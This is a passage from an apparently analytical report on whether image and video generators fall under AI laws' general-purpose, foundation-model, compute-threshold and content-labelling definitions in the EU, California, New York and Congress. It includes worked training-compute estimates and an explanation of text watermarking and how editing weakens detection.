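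| Task | What the video had to show | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | Black outlines of everything in a photograph | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised model |
| Segmentation | Each object in its own flat colour | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image model Nano Banana |
| Object extraction | One to nine animals lined up in a row, with none missing | Up to 93% | Veo 2 was around chance |
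| Image editing | A requested change and no others | Kept details well, but tended to add movement | – |
| Mazes (5×5) | A legal path to the goal | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Symmetry | The missing half of a pattern | Far ahead of both comparison models | Veo 2 and Nano Banana |
| Visual analogies | The fourth picture in "A is to B as C is to ?" | Right on colour and size, worse than chance on reflection and rotation | Veo 2 struggled with all of them |

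Taking the best of ten attempts makes the model look more reliable than it is. If it solved each maze only one time in seven, it would still succeed at least once in ten attempts almost 79% of the time. A user can see whether the circle crossed a wall and try again, but nobody can pick out the most accurate outline of a photograph without already having a correct one. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the symmetry task, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns.

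Another limit is that Google's service passes each prompt through an LLM that rewrites it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this LLM probably produced some of the solutions, such as the sudokus, but they treated it and the video generator as a single system. This limit matters more for the law than the previous one because Article 3(63) is about a model, so the LLM's abilities should not count towards the video generator's generality. They did find that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google LLM, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation task from the picture alone, so at least those results seem to come from the video model.

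The team works for Google DeepMind, which has an interest in a flattering result, but the team also reported failures. Veo 3 could not show how to fold laundry or plan how to get a sofa through a small door. The team expects such weaknesses to fade, as they did for early LLMs, which at first lagged behind specialised software.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on twelve kinds of visual reasoning and found some potential, but the model often failed when the object in question was small or partly hidden. In *Thinking in Frames* (2026), a video model coped well with unfamiliar path-finding and tangram puzzles, and did better on complicated paths when it could generate a longer video. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), which included sudokus, jigsaws and mazes, describes an "Illusion of Reasoning". Sora 2 Pro scored 85.5% for the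 visual quality of its working, but video models in general struggled with the logic of the puzzles. Still, according to *VGI-Bench* (2026), researchers who first judged video models as tools for making content, and then as simulators of the physical world, now also judge them as possible reasoners.

These results make it hard to call a leading video generator a single-task tool, but they do not come close to showing that it is as general as an LLM. Many of the successes do not meet the requirement in Article 3(63) that a model perform tasks "competently". A promising trend does not strengthen the case, because the definition concerns what a model can do, not what its successors might do. The evidence also comes from some of the strongest video models available. A plainer image generator may be able to do few of these things, yet the Commission's criterion still covers it. The argument for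 including that generator must rely on its many purposes and on recital 99, and a court would probably accept that argument.

### "Foundation model" in New York and California

New York's RAISE Act uses the term "foundation model". The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets three conditions, and a model must meet all of them:

- its training used "a broad data set";
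- its developer designed it "for generality of output";
- it is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has the same three conditions.

An image-only generator meets the first condition if "broad" refers to subject matter, since its training pictures may show almost anything. If "broad" means several kinds of data, the generator arguably still meets it, because it is trained on captions as well as pictures. The second condition is the most doubtful. A developer could argue that a model which outputs only pictures has no generality of output, while a regulator could argue that output is fully general if it can depict anything. The condition also depends on what the developer designed the model for, whereas the EU definition depends on what the model does. A company whose image generator unexpectedly turned out to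 be good at mazes would therefore have a better defence under New York's definition than under the EU's.

The third condition is easier for image generators to meet than its EU counterpart, because a model can be adaptable to a task that it cannot yet perform. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) retrained an image generator on a small amount of data for tasks such as estimating depth and marking out objects. The retrained model could still make pictures, and won 53.5% of comparisons with Nano Banana Pro on generating images from text and 47.8% on editing them. The researchers wanted to find out whether an image generator is a foundation model for visual understanding, and concluded that it is.

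Common usage also treats image generators as foundation models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers thirteen companies' flagship models, including Midjourney V7, an image generator. An image-only model therefore probably meets the definition, but this has little practical effect because the main duties apply only to "frontier" models, which have passed a far higher compute threshold than the EU's criterion. New York's law is also about catastrophes, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, and an image generator is unlikely to do either.

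### The eight test systems

The table assumes that the developer of each neural network used enough compute to pass the Commission's criterion.

| System | GPAI model in the EU? | "Foundation model" in New York and California? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text-only LLM | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Multimodal chat model | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Image-only generator | Yes, unless it is unusually narrow | Probably |
| 4. Text-to-video generator | Yes, with more evidence of generality | Probably |
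| 5. Image upscaler | No, as in the Commission's own example | No |
| 6. Diffusion language model | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Nudification app | The app is not a model; the image model inside it probably is one | The same |
| 8. Spreadsheet formula | No | No |

The diffusion language model is classified the same way as a conventional LLM because neither definition refers to how a model works. The duties described below fall on the company that trained the open image model behind the nudification app, because lightly retraining that model does not normally make the app's maker a provider of a GPAI model.

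### What an image company must do

According to the European Commission, the provider of any GPAI model must:

- write technical documentation about the model, including its design, training data and energy use, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of AI training;
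- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that releases a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but not from the two copyright duties. Providers of the most advanced models have further safety and security obligations.

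The documentation duties suit an image model about as well as an LLM. A firm that adds an image generator to a children's drawing app needs to know what the generator's filters block, just as a firm that adds an LLM to a legal tool needs to know how often it cites nonexistent cases. Generality is a sensible trigger for these duties, because more firms depend on a model with many uses.

General capability is a poor test for deciding which models the copyright duties should cover. The duties suit image generators well, since illustrators and photographers want to know whether a company trained on their work, but that concern doesn't depend on how many tasks the model performs. A music generator may have been trained on millions of songs, yet under the guidelines its provider needs neither a copyright policy nor a training summary because the model only makes music. If the purpose is to protect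 people whose work trains the models, the definition is too narrow, and a test based on the training data would fit better.

None of these duties directly covers the worst uses of image models. A company can document its model fully, respect every opt-out and still sell a generator that makes convincing sexual pictures of real people. Other provisions of the AI Act cover those uses.

### How image and video companies have responded

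Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the signatories, including two image-generation specialists, Black Forest Labs (which makes FLUX) and Bria AI. Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI and Adobe are not on the list. Google signed, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way and may get more questions from the AI Office.

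The training summaries are better evidence of behaviour, because anybody can read them. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) noted early in the year that none of the major providers that had released updated models had published one, more than six months after the official template came out. Five days after enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a rush of new summaries. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, has since raised its count to 80. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries from A+ to F, first for transparency and then for usefulness.

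| Company | Signed the code? | Summaries found for image and video models | Examples judged missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bria AI | Yes | FIBO (B+, A+) | FIBO 1.5 |
| Black Forest Labs | Yes | FLUX 3 (B, C) | FLUX.2 |
| Microsoft | Yes | MAI-Image-2.6 (C+, C) | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | GPT Images 2.0 (C+, D+) | Sora 2 |
| Google | Yes | – | Veo 3.1, Imagen 4 Fast |
| Adobe | No | Firefly (C+, B+) | – |
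| Meta | No | Muse Image (C, D+) | – |
| ByteDance | No | Seedance 2.5 (C, D+) | – |
| Midjourney | No | Image and video models (D, D+) | – |

The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary because some documents are hard to find and Google covers whole families of models in one summary, so it is difficult to tell what is included. Still, signing the code is clearly a poor guide to whether a company has published a summary. Adobe and Midjourney did not sign, yet both filed a form that only GPAI providers have to complete, so they have at least acted as if the definition covers them. The quality of the summaries doesn't seem to depend on the model's medium. OpenAI received the same two grades for its image model GPT Images 2.0 as for its language model GPT-5.5.

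Even a summary with above-average grades can give an artist very little information. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that the company trained FLUX 3 on more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. It names one public dataset and attributes the privately acquired data to "confidential commercial agreements". Its only statement on opt-outs is that the company's suppliers "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws". A photographer could not learn from this summary whether FLUX 3 was trained on a particular picture, or whom to ask.

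The same document describes FLUX 3 as a "video, image and action prediction output model with multimodal understanding capabilities". Black Forest Labs became known for image generators, but its newest model would be hard to present as a single-task tool. As companies broaden their products this way, fewer will be able to use the exception for narrow models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an image company contested a fine, the EU's Court of Justice might have to decide how many tasks image generation involves.

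## Definitions based on training compute

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York use thresholds for training compute, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), to identify the most advanced models. Regulators can apply such a threshold without determining how many tasks a model performs. The same threshold applies to text, image and video models, although training on video gives a model quite different abilities from training on text with the same amount of compute.

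### Estimating training compute

The standard estimate for a transformer is

$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes in training. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust it. This takes two more calculations of the same size, one for how the error depends on each parameter and one for how it depends on the numbers that each layer received. Those add four operations, for a total of six. In a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ includes only the parameters that each token actually passes through.

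The estimate also works for diffusion transformers, because the network makes only one noise estimate each time a picture comes up in training.

Take three imaginary models with 10 billion parameters each:

| Model | Training data | Tokens processed | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Images | 1 billion views at 4,096 tokens each | 4.1 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
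| Video | 100 million clips at about 112,000 tokens each | 11.2 trillion | 7 × 10²³ FLOP |

A "view" is one showing of a picture, so a picture shown five times counts as five views. The 4,096 tokens correspond to a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with each token covering a 16-by-16 square. A clip could be five seconds of video at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second. If the model's compressor keeps the first frame and merges the other 120 in groups of four, 31 steps remain. Each step has 80 by 45 tokens, so the clip has 111,600 tokens.

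The formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with each other in the attention step, which grows with the length of the sequence. If each of the three models has 48 layers and represents a token by 4,096 numbers, a plausible design for this size, full attention adds about 16% to the estimate for images. For video, it raises the estimate about fivefold, from 7 × 10²³ to about 3.6 × 10²⁴. Developers can avoid much of this extra compute by limiting which tokens attend to each other, or by doing most of the training on shorter and smaller clips.

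The formula also leaves out the separate networks that compress images and encode captions, and any computation used to make synthetic training data, such as the captions that many developers have a model write for their training images. Leaving out synthetic data can matter legally, because Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used to generate it towards a model's training compute.

### Where the legal lines fall

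| Rule | Threshold | Effect of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10²³ | Indicates a general-purpose model, if the model also produces the right kind of output |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings safety and security duties |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" |
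| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | 10²³ and 10²⁵ | Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals above the lower line and may not make certain deals above the higher one |

The Commission's first draft guidelines set the lowest EU compute threshold at 10²² floating-point operations, and the final version raised it to 10²³. All three imaginary models would still exceed it. The Stack reported that when the Commission published the final figure, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be. The threshold therefore covers far more than the few models most people have heard of.

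In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. In California and New York, any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is automatically covered, and the heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

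The leading language models can exceed all of these thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. But good language models can fall well below them. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that underlies the widely used DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the American one.

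Companies that sell image and video generators rarely publish both model size and the number of training tokens, so there are few firm estimates of their training compute. Under the formula, an image generator with 10 billion parameters would need about 40 billion image views during training to reach 10²⁵ operations and 400 billion to reach 10²⁶. Even a model ten times larger would need about 4 billion views to reach 10²⁵. An image-only generator is therefore unlikely to be a frontier model under American law.

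Training on video can take enough compute to cross regulatory thresholds. Black Forest Labs does not give the size of FLUX 3 or the resolution of its training clips, but it reports using more than a million hours of video. If the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model trained once on a million hours, in five-second clips at full resolution, the simple formula would give 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including the compute for full attention raises the estimate to about 2.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold for systemic risk. With just under four million hours, the estimate would exceed 10²⁶.

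These are upper estimates, because developers usually train on smaller clips first. Still, a video company could exceed a threshold meant for the most dangerous models, and it might have to count the operations used for attention to find out. The American statutes refer to all "integer or floating-point operations", so a company can't rely on the simple formula if the real number is five times higher.

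### Equal compute, unequal danger

The hypothetical text and video models use almost the same training compute by the simple formula, but they learn different things. The text model's operations go toward learning from arguments, instructions and program code. Many of the video model's operations go toward learning how water moves, how light falls on a face and what stays the same from one frame to the next. That knowledge helps in making a fake video of a politician but is nearly useless for breaking into a computer network.

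The amount of compute at which models become harmful also differs by type. A 10-billion-parameter language model is small by current standards and unlikely to give much help with a serious cyberattack, whereas an image generator trained with less than half as much compute can produce convincing sexual pictures of a real person. A threshold low enough to cover every such image generator would also cover hundreds of language models that pose little danger. A threshold of 10²⁶ excludes nearly all of the image generators. This is not a flaw in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which address catastrophes, but it means they are unlikely to do much about deepfakes.

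Some American rules have already set different compute thresholds for different kinds of training data. The Treasury prohibits certain investments in AI systems above 10²⁵ FLOP, but lowers the threshold to 10²⁴ for systems trained primarily on biological sequences such as DNA. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded, had a general threshold of 10²⁶ and a biological one of 10²³. A legislature could in principle set separate thresholds for image and video models, but it would first need to identify a harm that increases with the compute used to train them. Sexual images are a poor candidate because models trained with modest compute already make them well enough.

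### The case against compute thresholds, and the defence

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, make the fullest legal case against these thresholds. They accept that companies need a clear line, since a test with many qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty, but they think compute is the wrong thing to measure. Compute, the quality and variety of the data, and the training method all affect what a model can do, but none of them determines how people will use it. A compute threshold will therefore always include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

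They also expect the error to grow as developers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Besides newer architectures such as Griffin, they cite hierarchical reasoning models, which reason in internal numbers instead of written steps and have shown promising results with few parameters. The diffusion language model LLaDA is another example. It matched LLaMA3 8B on exam questions, though not on harder reasoning, and by the formula its training took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a sixth of LLaMA3 8B's. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier, weaker GPT-4.5.

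They also worry that a company might stop training just short of the threshold and release a model that is more biased and error-prone than it would otherwise have been. This could happen at companies near the threshold whose customers don't need the strongest model. It is less plausible at the frontier, where a laboratory that stopped early would give up its main selling point to avoid some paperwork.

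Governor Newsom raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill. He warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. A year later, he signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10²⁶. The law states that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks and might need further legislation. Anthropic, which supported the bill, called the threshold "an acceptable starting point".

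Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the best-known defence of compute-based definitions in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and argue that regulators should use it only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely. Evaluations of those models would then help determine which precautions their developers must take. Compute has advantages over a capability test as a first filter because it tends to rise with general ability, developers can calculate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it.

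An auditor can check training compute without access to the model by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the training run. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. This method also includes the operations used for attention, which the simple formula leaves out. By contrast, a regulator that relies on test results has to wait until the model exists, by which time the company may already be using it internally or someone may have stolen it.

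The defence succeeds for laws that use compute to decide who must test and report, but it is weaker for a law that imposes all its duties on models above the threshold and none on models below it. The AI Act is closer to what Heim and Koessler recommend, because the Commission can include models below the threshold and exclude models above it. The American statutes do not allow this for individual models, although SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

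### Distillation, fine-tuning and compute at use

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a company has its strongest model write a trillion tokens of worked solutions and trains a new 10-billion-parameter model on them. Training the new model takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table. Writing the solutions requires only the forward calculation, which takes two operations per active parameter per token. If the strongest model has 500 billion active parameters, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. If the EU counts that compute as synthetic data generation, the new model passes the threshold for general-purpose models but not the one for systemic risk. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the strongest model, perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

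An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, described by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, along with models distilled from them. In December 2025, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the act's text with SB 53's, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. The definitions published by the New York State Senate, which take effect in January 2027, omit the cost test and the rule on distillation. An Arizona bill copied both from the earlier version.

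Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, is easier for the law to include. New York adds the compute used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to the compute used for the original run. A developer that used 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 5 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

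Fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer is harder to deal with. If a small firm removes the safety training from an open frontier model, the result most likely still counts as a frontier model under New York's law, since the original training run is part of its compute total. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold, and the firm has used hardly any. The law would therefore place no obligations on the firm that made the model dangerous.

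Under the Commission's guidelines, according to The Stack, a company that adapts another's model takes on the duties of a general-purpose provider only if it uses more than a third of the resources that went into training the original. If the maker of a nudification app based on the imaginary image model shows the model 10,000 nude pictures ten times each, that comes to 100,000 views, or one ten-thousandth of the original training. Reaching a third would take more than 300 million views. The threshold is reasonable for the duty to write technical documentation, which would be disproportionate for a firm that made a small change, but it makes compute almost useless for identifying the maker of such an app.

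Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model after release. A 10-billion-parameter language model uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token it generates. A user who has it attempt a problem a thousand times and keeps the best answer uses a thousand times as much compute and may get a much better result, particularly in tasks such as hacking, where success is easy to check. Repeated attempts can also improve the results of video models. Wiedemer and colleagues reported Veo 3's performance for the best of ten attempts, and the extra attempts added nothing to the model's training compute.

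A legislator could add a limit on the compute used to run a model, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot control how much compute users apply and may not know the amount. Testing models with ample compute is probably a better remedy, and training compute would again be used to decide which models to test.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with Lori Trahan and others, has a detailed scope clause. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records the bill's referral to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science.

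The July text defines a "foundation model" by the same three conditions as California and New York. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The duties then depend on the developer's finances, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | Main added duty |
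|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with yearly audits |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed body to assess its safety measures continuously |

A multimodal chat model above the threshold is clearly covered. A video generator above it probably is too, though there is the same doubt about "generality of output" as under the state laws. The spending tests apply to the whole company, but they do not bring its smaller models into scope. Google could be a very large frontier developer because of its language models and still not have to produce a safety report on an image generator trained with 10²⁴ operations.

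The risks that the bill addresses also fit video generators poorly. They involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in which the model helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. The unsupervised acts include theft by false pretences, which could conceivably cover an autonomous fraud that relies on fake video calls. But the law would more obviously apply to the agent that planned the fraud than to the model that generated the video.

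The July text would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Oddly, the official would have to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms, which generally allow developers to reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute. If the compute needed fell below 10²⁶, the official could notice this in one of the reviews due at least every two years but could not lower the threshold in response. A threshold meant to track danger should be able to move both ways, though a power only to raise it makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary models will exceed it as chips get cheaper.

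Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws, whereas the July text was meant to override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law.

The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan proposal from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines federal requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence", including safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December that also applies to "frontier" systems, according to Targeted News Service. A day later, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the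 release of an advanced model. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes its subject as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

"Frontier" and "most advanced" suggest a leading language model to most people, but they could equally describe the best video generator. Whether a law covers that generator depends on the law's technical test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier federal bill that defined an "advanced artificial intelligence system" only by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Any video generator above that number would qualify, and so would a sufficiently large weather model. Adding the three foundation-model conditions would exclude the weather model but leave the video generator's status open to dispute. A test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking,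 would exclude nearly all image and video generators regardless of their compute.

### The eight test systems

A compute threshold classifies individual models rather than types of product, so each system in the table needs an assumed size. The first two systems are leading models of the scale of Grok 4. The image and video generators are the hypothetical ones described above, and the video generator uses full attention. The diffusion language model is LLaDA.

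| System | Training compute (FLOP) | European lines passed | "Frontier model" in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text-only LLM | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²³ and 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2. Multimodal chat model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²³ and 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 3. Image-only generator | About 3 × 10²³ | 10²³ | No |
| 4. Text-to-video generator | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | No |
| 5. Image upscaler | Usually well below 10²³ | None | No |
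| 6. Diffusion language model | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²³ | No |
| 7. Nudification app | About 3 × 10²³ for the open model, 3 × 10¹⁹ for the retraining | 10²³, by the open model | No |
| 8. Spreadsheet formula | None | None | No |

A text-only LLM with 10 billion parameters would move from the top of the table to the middle, next to the video generator, and a much larger diffusion language model would join the first two. The upscaler's figure is the roughest because a U-Net applies the same parameters at many points in an image, so the simple formula doesn't fit. The nudification app exceeds the lowest threshold only because of work another company did. The spreadsheet formula could reject every female applicant without using any training compute.

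## Definitions based on the kind of content produced

Laws on labelling AI content impose duties based on what a model produces, regardless of its size or versatility. This makes sense for preventing deception, because a fake photograph misleads people whichever model made it. Legislators disagree about whether these laws should cover text. China requires labels on text as well as pictures, while California requires them only on images, video and audio. The EU's AI Act has one rule that covers text and another that excludes it.

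### The duties in Article 50

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers, who put AI systems on the market, must add a hidden mark to the output. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must tell the public when certain content comes from AI. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

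The marking duty in Article 50(2) applies to any AI system that generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text. Software must be able to read the marks, and people must have a way to check for them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July, treat the four media as a complete list but define each one broadly. Text, for example, is any sequence of characters or numbers that a person can read for its meaning. The duty applies whether or not the content is deceptive, so a provider must mark a picture of a dragon as well as a faked news photograph.

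The guidelines exclude source code, very short outputs such as single words and image captions, and messages sent only between machines. Strictly technical material, such as an engineering design, can also go unmarked if it stays within the organisations that provide and use the system.

Deployers have a narrower duty under Article 50(4), which requires them to disclose a "deep fake". Article 3(60) defines the term, and the guidelines interpret each part of the definition.

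| Element | The Commission's interpretation |
|---|---|
| "image, audio or video content" | Text can't be a deep fake, however false it is |
| "resembles" | The similarity is high, but the content need not be identical to its subject |
| "existing" | The subject exists, or could plausibly exist |
| "persons, objects, places, entities or events" | Includes consumer goods, animals and realistic scenes |
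| "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" | Depends on the context and the likely audience, including any children or elderly people in it |

The Commission interprets the word "existing" broadly. It counts a realistic video of a company director who never lived as a deep fake, because such a person could have lived, but not a video of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. This interpretation fits the purpose of preventing deception, but the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a judge could well decide that "existing" excludes invented people.

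The labelling duty also depends on who made the deep fake. A customer who uses AI to add mould to a photograph of a delivered cake, then claims a refund, has made a deep fake of an object, but doesn't have to label it because the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. Somebody who did this regularly for money would count as acting professionally and would have to label each fraudulent photograph, though they would be unlikely to comply. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional are subject to a lighter version of the duty, under which the disclosure must not spoil the work.

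Article 50(4) has a separate rule for text. Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council decision, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. The human review must at least include checking the facts. If an editor approves an article and an AI system then rewrites part of it, the exception no longer applies.

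The text rule is mainly about accountability. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if it checks the article and takes responsibility for it, but a deep fake needs a label even if the newspaper has checked it. This distinction makes some sense, because readers know that anyone can write anything, but many people still take a photograph as evidence that something happened.

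### Editing with AI

Providers don't have to mark the results of "standard editing", or of changes that leave the input and its meaning substantially the same. The European Commission gives examples of what is exempt.

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Rewriting that changes style and meaning |
| Translating | Summarising |
| Sharpening a picture or removing red-eye | Replacing a face |
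| Blurring faces | Adding or removing people in a way that changes the meaning |
| Colouring a black-and-white photograph | Changing a person's skin colour or body shape |

The boundary is easy to get wrong. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide published three weeks after the guidelines, lists translation, face blurring and black-and-white conversion as changes that need a mark, although the Commission exempts all three. The exemption applies to each output separately, so if a photo app can both remove dust spots and insert people, its provider must mark only the pictures with inserted people.

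### What the code of practice requires for each medium

A provider can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The code treats different types of media differently.

| Medium | Hidden mark, added by the provider | Visible or audible disclosure, added by the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Signed metadata and a watermark | An "AI" icon, if the image is a deep fake |
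| Video | The same | The icon at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals, if the video is a deep fake |
| Audio | The same | A short spoken disclaimer at the start, if the audio is a deep fake |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF | The same | The icon, if the text informs the public without human review |
| Free-form text, such as a chat reply | A watermark only | The same as for text in a file |
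| Text under 200 tokens | None | The same as for text in a file |

Metadata is information attached to a file, while a watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself. For a video with sound, the guidelines require marks on both the pictures and the sound.

The drafters were unsure how to mark software code and very short texts, and asked for advice in the first draft of the code of practice (European Commission, 2025). The guidelines later excluded software code, and the final code of practice excluded very short texts. Providers may restrict their text detectors to journalists, researchers, authorities and other experts, because the results are less reliable. Detectors for images, audio and video must be open to the public if the public may see the content.

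### Putting a watermark into text

The program that picks each token from an LLM's probabilities can hide a pattern in the text by slightly biasing its choices. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a well-known way of doing this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*:

1. The program combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random number.
2. It uses this number to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The lists can be of equal size.
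3. It raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so that they win more often when several words would fit.
4. It picks a token and makes new lists for the next one.

Readers don't notice because the lists change with every token. A detector that has the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. In ordinary writing about half should be green. If $G$ of $T$ tokens are green, the detector computes

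$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. A score above 4 occurs by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 texts.

Suppose the bias makes 70% of the tokens green. A 200-token text then has 140 green tokens instead of 100, and a score of about 5.7. With the same bias, a 50-token text scores only 2.8. Editing weakens the signal further. Each replaced word affects two tokens, because the new word may be red and the detector also recreates the wrong list for the word after it. Replacing every fourth word therefore affects half of the tokens and reduces the expected green share to 60%. The table shows how often the score would exceed 4 under these assumptions.

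| Length in tokens | Detected if unedited | Detected after replacing every fourth word |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | Under 1% |
| 100 | 46% | About 1% |
| 200 | 96% | 11% |
| 800 | Almost always | About 95% |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their watermarking method on about 500 texts of roughly 200 tokens for each setting. With a moderate bias, the detector missed at most 1.6% of them. A follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), tested watermarked text that people had heavily paraphrased. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise it, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

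These results make the code's 200-token limit look reasonable for unedited text. The code also requires marks to survive paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, as far as technically feasible. The results show that this is demanding, and for a short chat reply it often won't be feasible.

Some text is hard to watermark at any length. If a user asks for the exact wording of a treaty, there is only one correct next word at each point, so the program can't favour green words without introducing errors. Computer code is also hard to watermark, since much of its syntax is fixed.

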